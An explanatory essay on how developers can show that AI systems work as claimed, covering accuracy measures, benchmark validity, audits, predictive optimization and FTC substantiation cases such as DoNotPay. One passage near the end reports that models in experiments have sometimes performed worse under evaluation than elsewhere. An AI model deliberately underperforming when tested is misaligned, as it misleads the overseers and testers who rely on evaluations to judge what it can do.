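# Demonstrating that AI systems work as claimed before they are released to the public

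## What it means to show that an AI system works

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that infers from the data it receives how to produce an output, such as a prediction, text, a recommendation or a decision. Hospitals use such systems to pick out patients who may be falling ill, schools to look for weapons, and welfare offices to choose which applications to investigate. Before a system is put to use, the developer that built it, the vendor that sells it (often the same company) or the public body that bought it has usually said that it can do the job. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given task to a given standard. A demonstration is evidence that the claim is true, in a form that someone other than the developer can examine.

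Such claims get little outside scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judged that AI systems get less than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Whether developers should have to show that a system works before the public depends on it is a policy question, but debating it clearly requires some agreement on what "works" means and what counts as evidence.

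### Three meanings of functionality

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, considered three definitions of functionality and found fault with each. The dictionary defines it as fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. For example, a vendor may intend its software to judge a person's character from a photograph of their face, but no engineering can make the software fit for that use because there is no plausible link between the photograph and the person's character.

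Another definition is that a system works if it does what its vendor claims. This is probably the easiest definition to test, but the vendor picks the specification. Suppose a company promises that its hospital translation tool will translate 95% of words correctly, and it does. If the other 5% include the doses, the tool meets its specification but is useless on the ward.

A standard based on the expectations of everyone affected would cover the doses, but it would also cover objections that aren't about whether the system works. For example, a commuter may expect not to have their face scanned at all. A face-recognition system that identifies every passenger correctly would not meet that expectation, but it would be odd to call the system broken, because the commuter objects to anyone using it.

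Functionality can be defined as whether a system does what its vendor sells it to do, or what its user deploys it to do, in actual use.

### Making a claim testable

The claim that an AI system is "95% accurate" is too vague to test. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a template for a testable claim, which states the amount of some concept, in which instances, and from which population. One of their examples is a tutoring system's average performance on standardised questions from a Korean university entrance exam in mathematics. This wording makes clear that the score applies to that exam and not to mathematics in general. The choice of population can also change the result. If testers want to know how often a chatbot produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but sample sessions in which people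 deliberately provoked it, they will vastly overestimate the problem.

A claim about a product must also state the conditions of use and a comparison. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* distinguishes several comparisons, including model against clinician, model against model, and clinicians reading with the system's help against clinicians reading without it. A hospital that plans to keep its radiologists needs the last of these, and testing the model against a clinician does not provide it. A version of "95% accurate" specific enough to be tested and found false might be that the system correctly sorts 95% of chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia, while the duty doctor alone correctly sorts 91%. The X-rays would be of adult emergency patients at three named hospitals, taken on portable machines, and a panel of radiologists would provide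 the reference diagnoses.

The missing details can hide a system's limits. Workado, an American company, advertised that its detector could tell AI-written from human-written text with over 98% accuracy. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developer had tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. The detector was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-written text.

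Sometimes a claimed error rate lacks a unit. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (a rate of seriously false or misleading output) of less than 1 per 100,000, without specifying whether that meant notes, sentences or words. The Texas attorney general alleged that the claim was misleading. The law firm Troutman (2024) reports that the company denied any violation in the settlement but agreed to disclose what such metrics mean if it advertises them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate them.

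### Measures of accuracy

Any system that raises alarms can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive is an alarm over a real case and a false positive is an alarm over nothing. A false negative is a real case that the system misses, and a true negative is a non-case that it leaves alone. Three measures follow:

- Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system detects = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
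- Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)
- Positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

The base rate is how common the target is among those checked, and it matters more than most people expect. Suppose a weapons detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10 of the 10,000 people who walk through it carry a weapon.

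| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries a weapon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Carries no weapon | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

Nine of the roughly 509 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 1.8%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the detector as "95% accurate", because it classified 95% of the 10,000 people correctly. A device that never sounded an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

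Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic or, necessarily, with the machine. If 1,000 of the 10,000 carried weapons, the same detector would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, and two alarms in three would be right. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

At the original base rate of 1 in 1,000, specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for half the alarms to be correct. Whether 1.8% is tolerable depends on what follows an alarm. An alarm raises the chance that a given person is armed from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57, which may justify a quick look in a bag but would hardly justify calling armed police.

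The FTC describes Workado's 53% figure in two ways. Its analysis gives 53% as the rate on AI-written text, which would make it a sensitivity and would not show how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-written. Its press statement gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and compares the product to a coin toss, which fits only this second reading. On either reading, the figure is far below the claimed 98%.

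Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the system ranks a random real case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing systems, but a system in use operates at one threshold at a time, and the AUROC does not account for the base rate. The invented detector, scored as alarm or no alarm, has an AUROC of 0.925 even though 98% of its alarms are false.

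The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* calls for studies to report the full table of right and wrong results. Many of the studies it covers gave too little information to reconstruct one. The number of real cases in a test also matters, because a small number leaves the result uncertain. If a tester carries ten weapons through a detection gate and hears nine alarms, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

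Even an honest accuracy figure can hide a lot. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used eight configurations of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared the results with human coders' labels. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different configurations. Keeping only the questions that all eight labelled the same way raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing which cases the testers left out.

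### Whether the test measures the right thing

All of these measures assume that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. It matters for AI because users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a score on one mathematics test is only a proxy for that (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Professional exams are also proxies. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor as saying that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

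Developers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

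*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. A sample question says that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The correlations do not prove that BBQ measures reasoning, since a general ability may raise scores on many tests at once, and the researchers did not adjust for that. Whether BBQ accuracy measures bias matters because it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

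Consistent labels are not necessarily valid. In Yorke's experiment, there were 191 questions on which all eight configurations agreed on a label but the human coders had chosen a different one. The humans may have been wrong on some of these, but agreement among eight versions of one model is weak evidence of that.

### Kinds of evidence, from weaker to stronger

1. A staged demonstration, in which the developer chooses the task and shows the result, can establish that the system is able to succeed at least once.
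2. A developer's own test can establish how often the system succeeds on cases that the developer selected.
3. An independent test, in which someone else selects the cases and keeps them hidden, can establish that the success rate does not depend on the developer's selection or on the system having met the answers in training.
4. External validation, which tests the finished system on data from places or people that played no part in building it, can establish whether performance carries over to them.
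5. A pilot, a limited trial in real conditions before full use, can establish how the system performs amid the staff, equipment and public that it will actually meet.
6. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system, can establish that a difference in outcomes is due to the system.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A two-week pilot in which no real case turns up gives less evidence about sensitivity than a large external validation. The later items also measure something different from the earlier ones, because an accurate system may change nothing if staff ignore it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists separate medical reporting guidelines for the different stages: STARD-AI for accuracy studies, DECIDE-AI for early live use and CONSORT-AI for trials.

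Even an independent test may give a particular buyer little information about whether a system will meet their needs. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme that scores volunteered models on sealed data, but NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

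### Audits, and who pays for them

An audit compares a system, or the organisation behind it, with stated claims or standards. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention in which a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, and the other party to a contract, such as a buyer, conducts or commissions a second-party audit. A body independent of both the developer and the buyer conducts a third-party audit.

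Sources disagree about how independent an assessor must be. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts auditors as third parties only if they have no contract with the developer, and classes hired consultants as second parties. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) require only that assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company might qualify. The difference matters because audited companies pay for most third-party audits of algorithms today, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). That paper's scale of independence runs from self-review to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access.

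A fully independent auditor may have no access to the company's data or internal records. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, each relying less on the company's word than the one below. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Kim and colleagues also distinguish audits of a company's procedures from audits of the technology itself. The distinction matters because a company can have excellent procedures while its product fails at its task.

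### Why testing continues after release

A test shows only how a system behaved when it was tested. Developers update models and the surrounding software, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

A system's surroundings can change even when its software does not. If people hear about the invented detector and only 5 in 10,000 now bring weapons, the share of alarms that are correct falls by half, to about 0.9%. People may also learn how to get a weapon past the detector.

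Some failures are too rare for any affordable trial to reveal. If a system runs 10,000 times without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about 300 times daily. The problem is acute for driverless cars, whose driving data also has measurement problems of its own. Monitoring after release cannot replace evidence gathered beforehand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that when external auditors arrive only after deployment, remedies come late and harm can spread in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

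## Why developers are asked to prove their claims

The people harmed when an AI system fails are often not the ones who chose to use it. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him only two years later. Raji and colleagues open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with this case. They argue that scholars and policymakers debate whether such systems are fair, explainable or too powerful without first asking whether they work.

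### The assumption that systems work

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the term "functionality assumption" for the unspoken premise that a system already in use does its job. The paper describes this assumption as expected among vendors but more surprising among critics. For example, critics of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, warned that it could steer voters by profiling their personalities, although its product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

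Audits of hiring software often assume that the software works. Auditors often check whether it meets the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but they rarely check whether it picks better workers. Software that chose at random from a large pool of applicants would normally pass. Explanations of lending decisions can rest on the same assumption, because telling rejected borrowers how to raise their score helps them only if the score is related to repayment.

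Raji and colleagues say that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, because it has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. This is right about products that do nothing useful, but performance is usually a matter of degree. The invented weapons detector, for example, finds nine weapons in ten, but most of its alarms are false. People have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of such a product, and they need to test it first to learn its error rates.

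### Four groups of failure

To show that the assumption is unsafe, the researchers used a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had billed the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the technology's own failure had caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause, then compared their tags and merged them into four groups.

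Some tasks are impossible, however good the engineering. Police forces buy software to predict crime, but accurate prediction would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen. Those records don't exist, because police data depends on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

Engineering failures come from choices made while building the system. In 2011, Idaho set out to use an algorithm to calculate how much Medicaid assistance (public health coverage) people with developmental and intellectual disabilities should receive. When some people's allowances fell sharply, officials refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered them to disclose it. The developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and nonsensical values, then derived the formula from the rest.

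Deployment failures appear only once people start using a system. For example, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year, which greatly increased the chance of identifying the wrong person.

In the last group, communication failures, the seller misstates what the product can do or how to use it. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face-recognition product on members of Congress. At its default setting, the product falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it hadn't known that the default needed changing.

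These cases show that AI systems fail in many ways, but not how often, because the researchers chose only failures, and only from incidents that somebody had noticed. The paper's opening claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work" therefore needs other support. Some of the studies it cites support the more modest claim that some AI systems have been badly tested. In a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared diagnostic AI with clinicians, the median study used four human experts, and over 90% of the studies did not make their full data and code available. A badly tested product may still be good, but bad testing is enough to justify asking for better evidence.

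### What the law can do about a broken product

Deciding whether an algorithm discriminates unlawfully can be hard, but Raji and colleagues argue that existing law becomes much easier to apply when a case is about the more familiar question of whether a product does what the seller promised. In the United States, which their discussion covers, regulators can already act against misleading claims about a product, and warranty law requires goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose. Discrimination suits also become easier, because an employer whose hiring test screens out one group more than another must be able to show that the test predicts performance at all. Government agencies have a similar problem, because due process forbids arbitrary decisions and a system that doesn't work gives no sound basis for any decision.

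Warranty and product liability law both leave gaps. Warranty damages rarely go much beyond the sale price, so they help a hospital that bought a useless tool more than a patient the tool harmed. Product liability covers injured third parties, but as of 2022 defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, partly because courts had not settled whether software counts as a product.

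All these remedies also come after the harm, and they require someone to prove the failure, which can be difficult, as a British case from the same paper shows. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent stand-ins to their English exams. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results and began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the accusation of cheating.

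If ETS or the Home Office had been required to establish the error rate first, the students would not have had to argue about it in court. Raji and colleagues therefore want mass deployment to require, at a minimum, an adequate assessment of whether a system works and honest communication of the results.

### Predictive optimization

A stronger version of the demand concerns predictive optimization. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use the term for systems in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and someone makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. A college that predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions is using predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score is not, and neither is one that trains a model to imitate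 its admissions officers.

The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Others scored job applicants, borrowers and families under suspicion of mistreating a child. Developers commonly claimed accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The paper sets seven flaws against those claims:

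1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring is wasted. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely.
2. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something else. Optum's ImpactPro used future healthcare costs to stand for healthcare needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest.
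3. The training data rarely matches the place of use. The Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in that data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS had access to 137 features of each defendant, yet a simple model with two features did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.
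5. Technical adjustments cannot remove every difference in performance between groups.
6. A proper appeals process uses up the savings. People need an explanation, access to their data and somebody to review the decision. A Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and gave them no recourse.
7. People adapt to being scored. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly", and a defendant can easily work out the better answer.

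The fifth flaw is mathematical. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 60% in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group 500 people will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. The tool correctly flags 300 people in the first group and 120 in the second. Since only 60% of its flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 200 people in the first group and 80 in the second. The false positive rate is therefore 40% in the first group (200 of 500 non-reoffenders) but 10% in the second (80 of 800). As long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, it can't equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

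### Who should have to justify the system

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that a proposed system should be rejected by default unless whoever wants to use it can explain how it avoids each flaw they identify. They supply 27 questions for this purpose. At present, they say, civil society has to show repeatedly that such systems are harmful.

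Those who ask developers for proof argue mainly that the flaws in existing systems come from steps every such project takes, such as choosing something measurable to predict and training on past records, so a new system will probably share them. They also argue that anyone who exercises power over others owes them a justification. They add that the public accepted these systems because of claims about accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that this acceptance has no basis if the claims are false.

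The evidence for the first reason is uneven. The researchers checked each of the eight systems for each of the seven flaws, and they report concrete or partial evidence in all 56 cases. Partial evidence can be evidence about a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, they report only partial evidence of all seven flaws. They attribute such gaps to developers' secrecy and a shortage of research. The gaps weaken the case against Velogica, but they are also a reason to move the burden of proof to the developer, who has data that outsiders lack.

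The paper discusses developers and decision-makers together and doesn't divide the work between them, but the flaws suggest a way to divide it. A developer knows what the model predicts and from which data, while only the court or welfare office knows how it will use the score and on whom. Each would have to supply its own part of the evidence.

The burden of proof also varies with the stakes. It is heavier for public bodies and for decisions that have severe consequences, impose burdens on people, or affect people who can't go elsewhere. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them an advertisement has little to justify. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) is less demanding, and offers questions for teams to discuss and document when they consider building a predictive tool.

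### Objections to asking for proof first

Pre-release tests miss much of what happens in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an "evaluation gap" and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. People who want proof before release largely accept this limitation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls the current mix of fixed benchmarks and case-by-case checks insufficient. The abstract of a talk by Raji (Bay Area Science, 2026) recommends adding incident reports, workflow simulations and pilots.

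So the objection is a reason to make early tests more like real use and not to rely on benchmarks alone. Early tests are still needed, because a system that fails under easy conditions will seldom succeed under hard ones. They also provide baselines, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out. Without a baseline, a hospital that finds a high error rate a year after installation can't tell whether the system has deteriorated or was always that bad.

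Delay is a more serious problem, because people lose the benefits of a good system while they wait. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, have since stressed this loss. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" and bans on legal advice from AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI's benefits are "overstated and underproven". If that is true of a given product, people lose little by waiting for proof.

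Delaying a product for a trial does more harm the more likely the product is to work. Suppose a hospital tool would save ten lives a year if it works and cause ten deaths a year if it doesn't. If the chances are even, using it untested saves no lives on average, so a year's trial loses nothing and may save many lives later. If the tool is 90% likely to work, using it at once saves eight lives a year on average, and a year's trial gives up those eight. Afterwards the hospital saves nine a year on average instead of eight, because it uses the tool only if it works, so making up for the delay takes another eight years. It takes longer still if staff would soon have noticed a failing tool without a trial.

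The objection is therefore strong where there is already good evidence from similar products and failures are easy to see, but weak in cases like Idaho's, where the people affected could not even learn how the system worked. Kapoor and colleagues respond to slow drug trials by asking how to make testing faster and more efficient, which would shorten delays without giving up the evidence.

Defenders of AI systems also say that the systems should be compared with the human decisions they replace, not with perfection. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials rarely test whether their written rules achieve anything. Judges, for example, did not have to publish their error rates before they began setting bail. A rule that blocked every imperfect AI system could leave people subject to worse decisions.

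But "better than the present method" is also a capability claim that has to be tested. When COMPAS was tested against untrained people, it did no better than they did. The present method also isn't the only alternative. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, can match machine learning on a range of tasks. For scarce places or grants, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. A developer who defends a flawed system by comparing it with humans therefore still has to show that it does better than they do.

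Large firms can afford proof more easily than small ones. A trial that costs the same for everyone is a minor expense for a company with thousands of customers but may put one with three out of business. Requiring more proof where the stakes are higher, as Wang and colleagues propose, would spare many small firms, though not those building medical or welfare systems, where the evidence costs most. Public bodies could help by paying for shared tests. Small firms don't benefit from a lack of proof either, because buyers who can't compare results tend to go by reputation and marketing. Raji and colleagues recount how the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson after spending $62 million without getting results. A small competitor with a better product would have gained from a rule requiring both companies to publish test results.

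### What has aged since 2022

Raji and colleagues' judgement that it is "extremely premature" to fear losing control of a highly intelligent AI is out of date. They wrote that anyone who thinks the danger is that AI will work too well must first suppose that it works at all. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had improved a longstanding bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

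The 2022 paper is also a poor guide to how well AI works now, because its cases end in 2021, the year before the release of ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute still cited it in 2025 as evidence that AI systems in many cases "fail profoundly at even basic tasks".

The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the burden of proof has moved. On this view, it was once reasonable to assume that AI could not do a given task until someone showed otherwise, but now those who say it can't should give their reasons. This is persuasive about what AI can do in general, but much less so about whether a particular product does a particular job in a particular hospital. Better models make it more likely that someone could build a good product, which is a reason for more optimism before the test. A hospital still can't tell from this whether its vendor has built one, whether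 its records are accurate or whether its nurses read the alerts.

Some evidence also suggests that AI systems' dependability has improved more slowly than their ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or issuing refunds, and ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but a manager can learn which tasks not to give the second agent.

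Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved only a little. Many models still had trouble when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The newer models did estimate their own chances of success more accurately and break the rules of their tasks less often. The study used only two benchmarks, and the newest models in it, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may have narrowed since. The researchers recommend requiring agents to be more reliable the less people supervise them. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

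Several of the older criticisms apply however good the model is. No model can learn from a crime that nobody recorded, and perfectly predicting who will be arrested is not the same as predicting who will offend. The claim that social outcomes are hard to predict is the most open to revision, since a stronger model may find patterns that COMPAS missed.

People can think highly of AI and still ask for evidence that it works. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and rejects the label of sceptic, while leading a team that studies what matters for real-world use beyond capability. Despite the progress since 2022, developers still need evidence about each product and each use. As systems become able to do more, developers also need to show that they won't do harmful things that are within their abilities. This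 is harder to test than whether a product works, because models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A tester who sees such a model fail at a dangerous task can't be sure that the model is unable to do it.

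## Legal AI products and the rule that advertising claims need evidence

In the United States, a company must have evidence for its advertising claims about a product before it makes them, a duty lawyers call substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The rule is decades older than today's AI products and applies to them without any new law. It matters a good deal for legal services because customers often buy help with a contract or court filing when they can't judge for themselves whether it is sound.

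### How the rule works

The FTC announced the rule in 1972, in a case about a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, the FTC warned that an advertiser without a "reasonable basis" for a claim would break the law even if the claim was true.

In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC explained why advertisers need evidence even for claims that turn out to be true. An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has grounds for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller who guesses has therefore misled customers about the evidence, even if the product works.

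BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* describes the 1984 statement as largely built on factors from the Pfizer case. Applying it involves four steps:

1. Work out what the ad claims, including what it implies. The seller has to answer only for reasonable interpretations.
2. Check whether the ad mentions any evidence. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests, and one who writes "doctors recommend" must have the doctors.
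3. If the ad mentions none, and nothing else shows what customers expect, decide how much evidence would be a reasonable basis. The FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable.
4. Compare that with the evidence the seller held before the ad ran.

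The FTC gives no formula for combining the six factors in the third step. Suppose one chatbot appeals parking tickets and another writes divorce settlements. A bad appeal costs the customer little more than the fine, but a customer with a bad settlement could lose their house. Comparing the parking chatbot's past appeals with ones drivers wrote themselves might be enough to support claims about it. For the divorce chatbot, the seller would probably need family lawyers to examine a large sample of settlements. The factors also partly answer the worry that a duty to prove claims keeps useful products off the market, since the FTC can accept less evidence when it is expensive to gather and mistakes do little harm.

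A seller who advertises a claim without adequate evidence can't fix the violation by running the tests later. The FTC considers later evidence for only three purposes: deciding whether to bring a case, judging whether the earlier evidence was adequate, and deciding how broad an order should be. But it also says that bringing a case is "often inappropriate" if later evidence proves the claim true, so a seller who guessed right has still broken the law but will often avoid a case. These limits apply only when the FTC charges that a claim lacked evidence; if it charges that the claim was false, evidence from any date counts.

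The rule does not require the seller to publish the evidence. The FTC used to send public demands for evidence to whole industries, but it concluded in 1984 that these were costly and achieved little more than investigating companies one at a time did. Since then it has relied on nonpublic requests to individual companies. A demonstration requires that someone other than the developer can examine the evidence. Under this rule the FTC can, but it sees the evidence only if it asks for it.

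### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its ads offered "ironclad" demand letters, divorce settlements and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC took these ads to mean that the service operated like a human lawyer, applying the relevant law to each customer's situation and avoiding complications such as missed filing deadlines. The company's website also displayed a glowing quotation attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young writers.

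According to the FTC, when a customer used the service to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked only for a "short phrase" about the incident. It then invited questions and concerns, but replied to anything the customer typed with the same irrelevant message about editing their profile. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be expensive. Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the FTC alleged it could not do.

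According to the FTC, DoNotPay had not tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of those features produced, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on ChatGPT, and none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of American law.

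A suitable test would not have been hard to design. The claim compared the service with lawyers, so DoNotPay could have given the same 200 sets of facts to the service and to practising lawyers, then asked other lawyers to grade the letters without knowing who or what had written them. If each letter took half an hour to grade, at $300 an hour, grading all 400 would have cost $60,000. That is a real expense for a small company, but it is modest relative to DoNotPay's ambitions, since its chief executive talked of replacing a $200 billion industry.

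The FTC did not run such a test either, and the rule did not require it to. Its main charge was that the claims were "false or misleading or were not substantiated", which it could support by showing that DoNotPay had not done the testing. The complaint mentions subscribers who received documents that were not fit for use, but gives no count. The case is therefore good evidence that DoNotPay had no basis for its claim, but it doesn't establish how often the letters were wrong. DoNotPay also settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge weighed them.

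The FTC's final order of January 2025, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, required the company to pay $193,000. That equals a year's fees from about 900 subscribers at $36 every two months, a price the company charged for part of the period. DoNotPay also had to email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, it may not advertise that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise, conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people, and accepted in the profession as likely to give accurate results. DoNotPay must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customers' complaints.

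The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had wanted the order to go further and require DoNotPay to carry out audits before deployment and throughout the life of the service, and to obtain independent evaluations from the developer of the underlying AI. The FTC (2025) replied that the order dealt sufficiently with the company's claims "without specifically mandating testing and auditing". The order therefore doesn't prevent DoNotPay from selling an untested legal chatbot, provided the company says nothing misleading about what the chatbot can do.

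### Legal research tools and hallucinations

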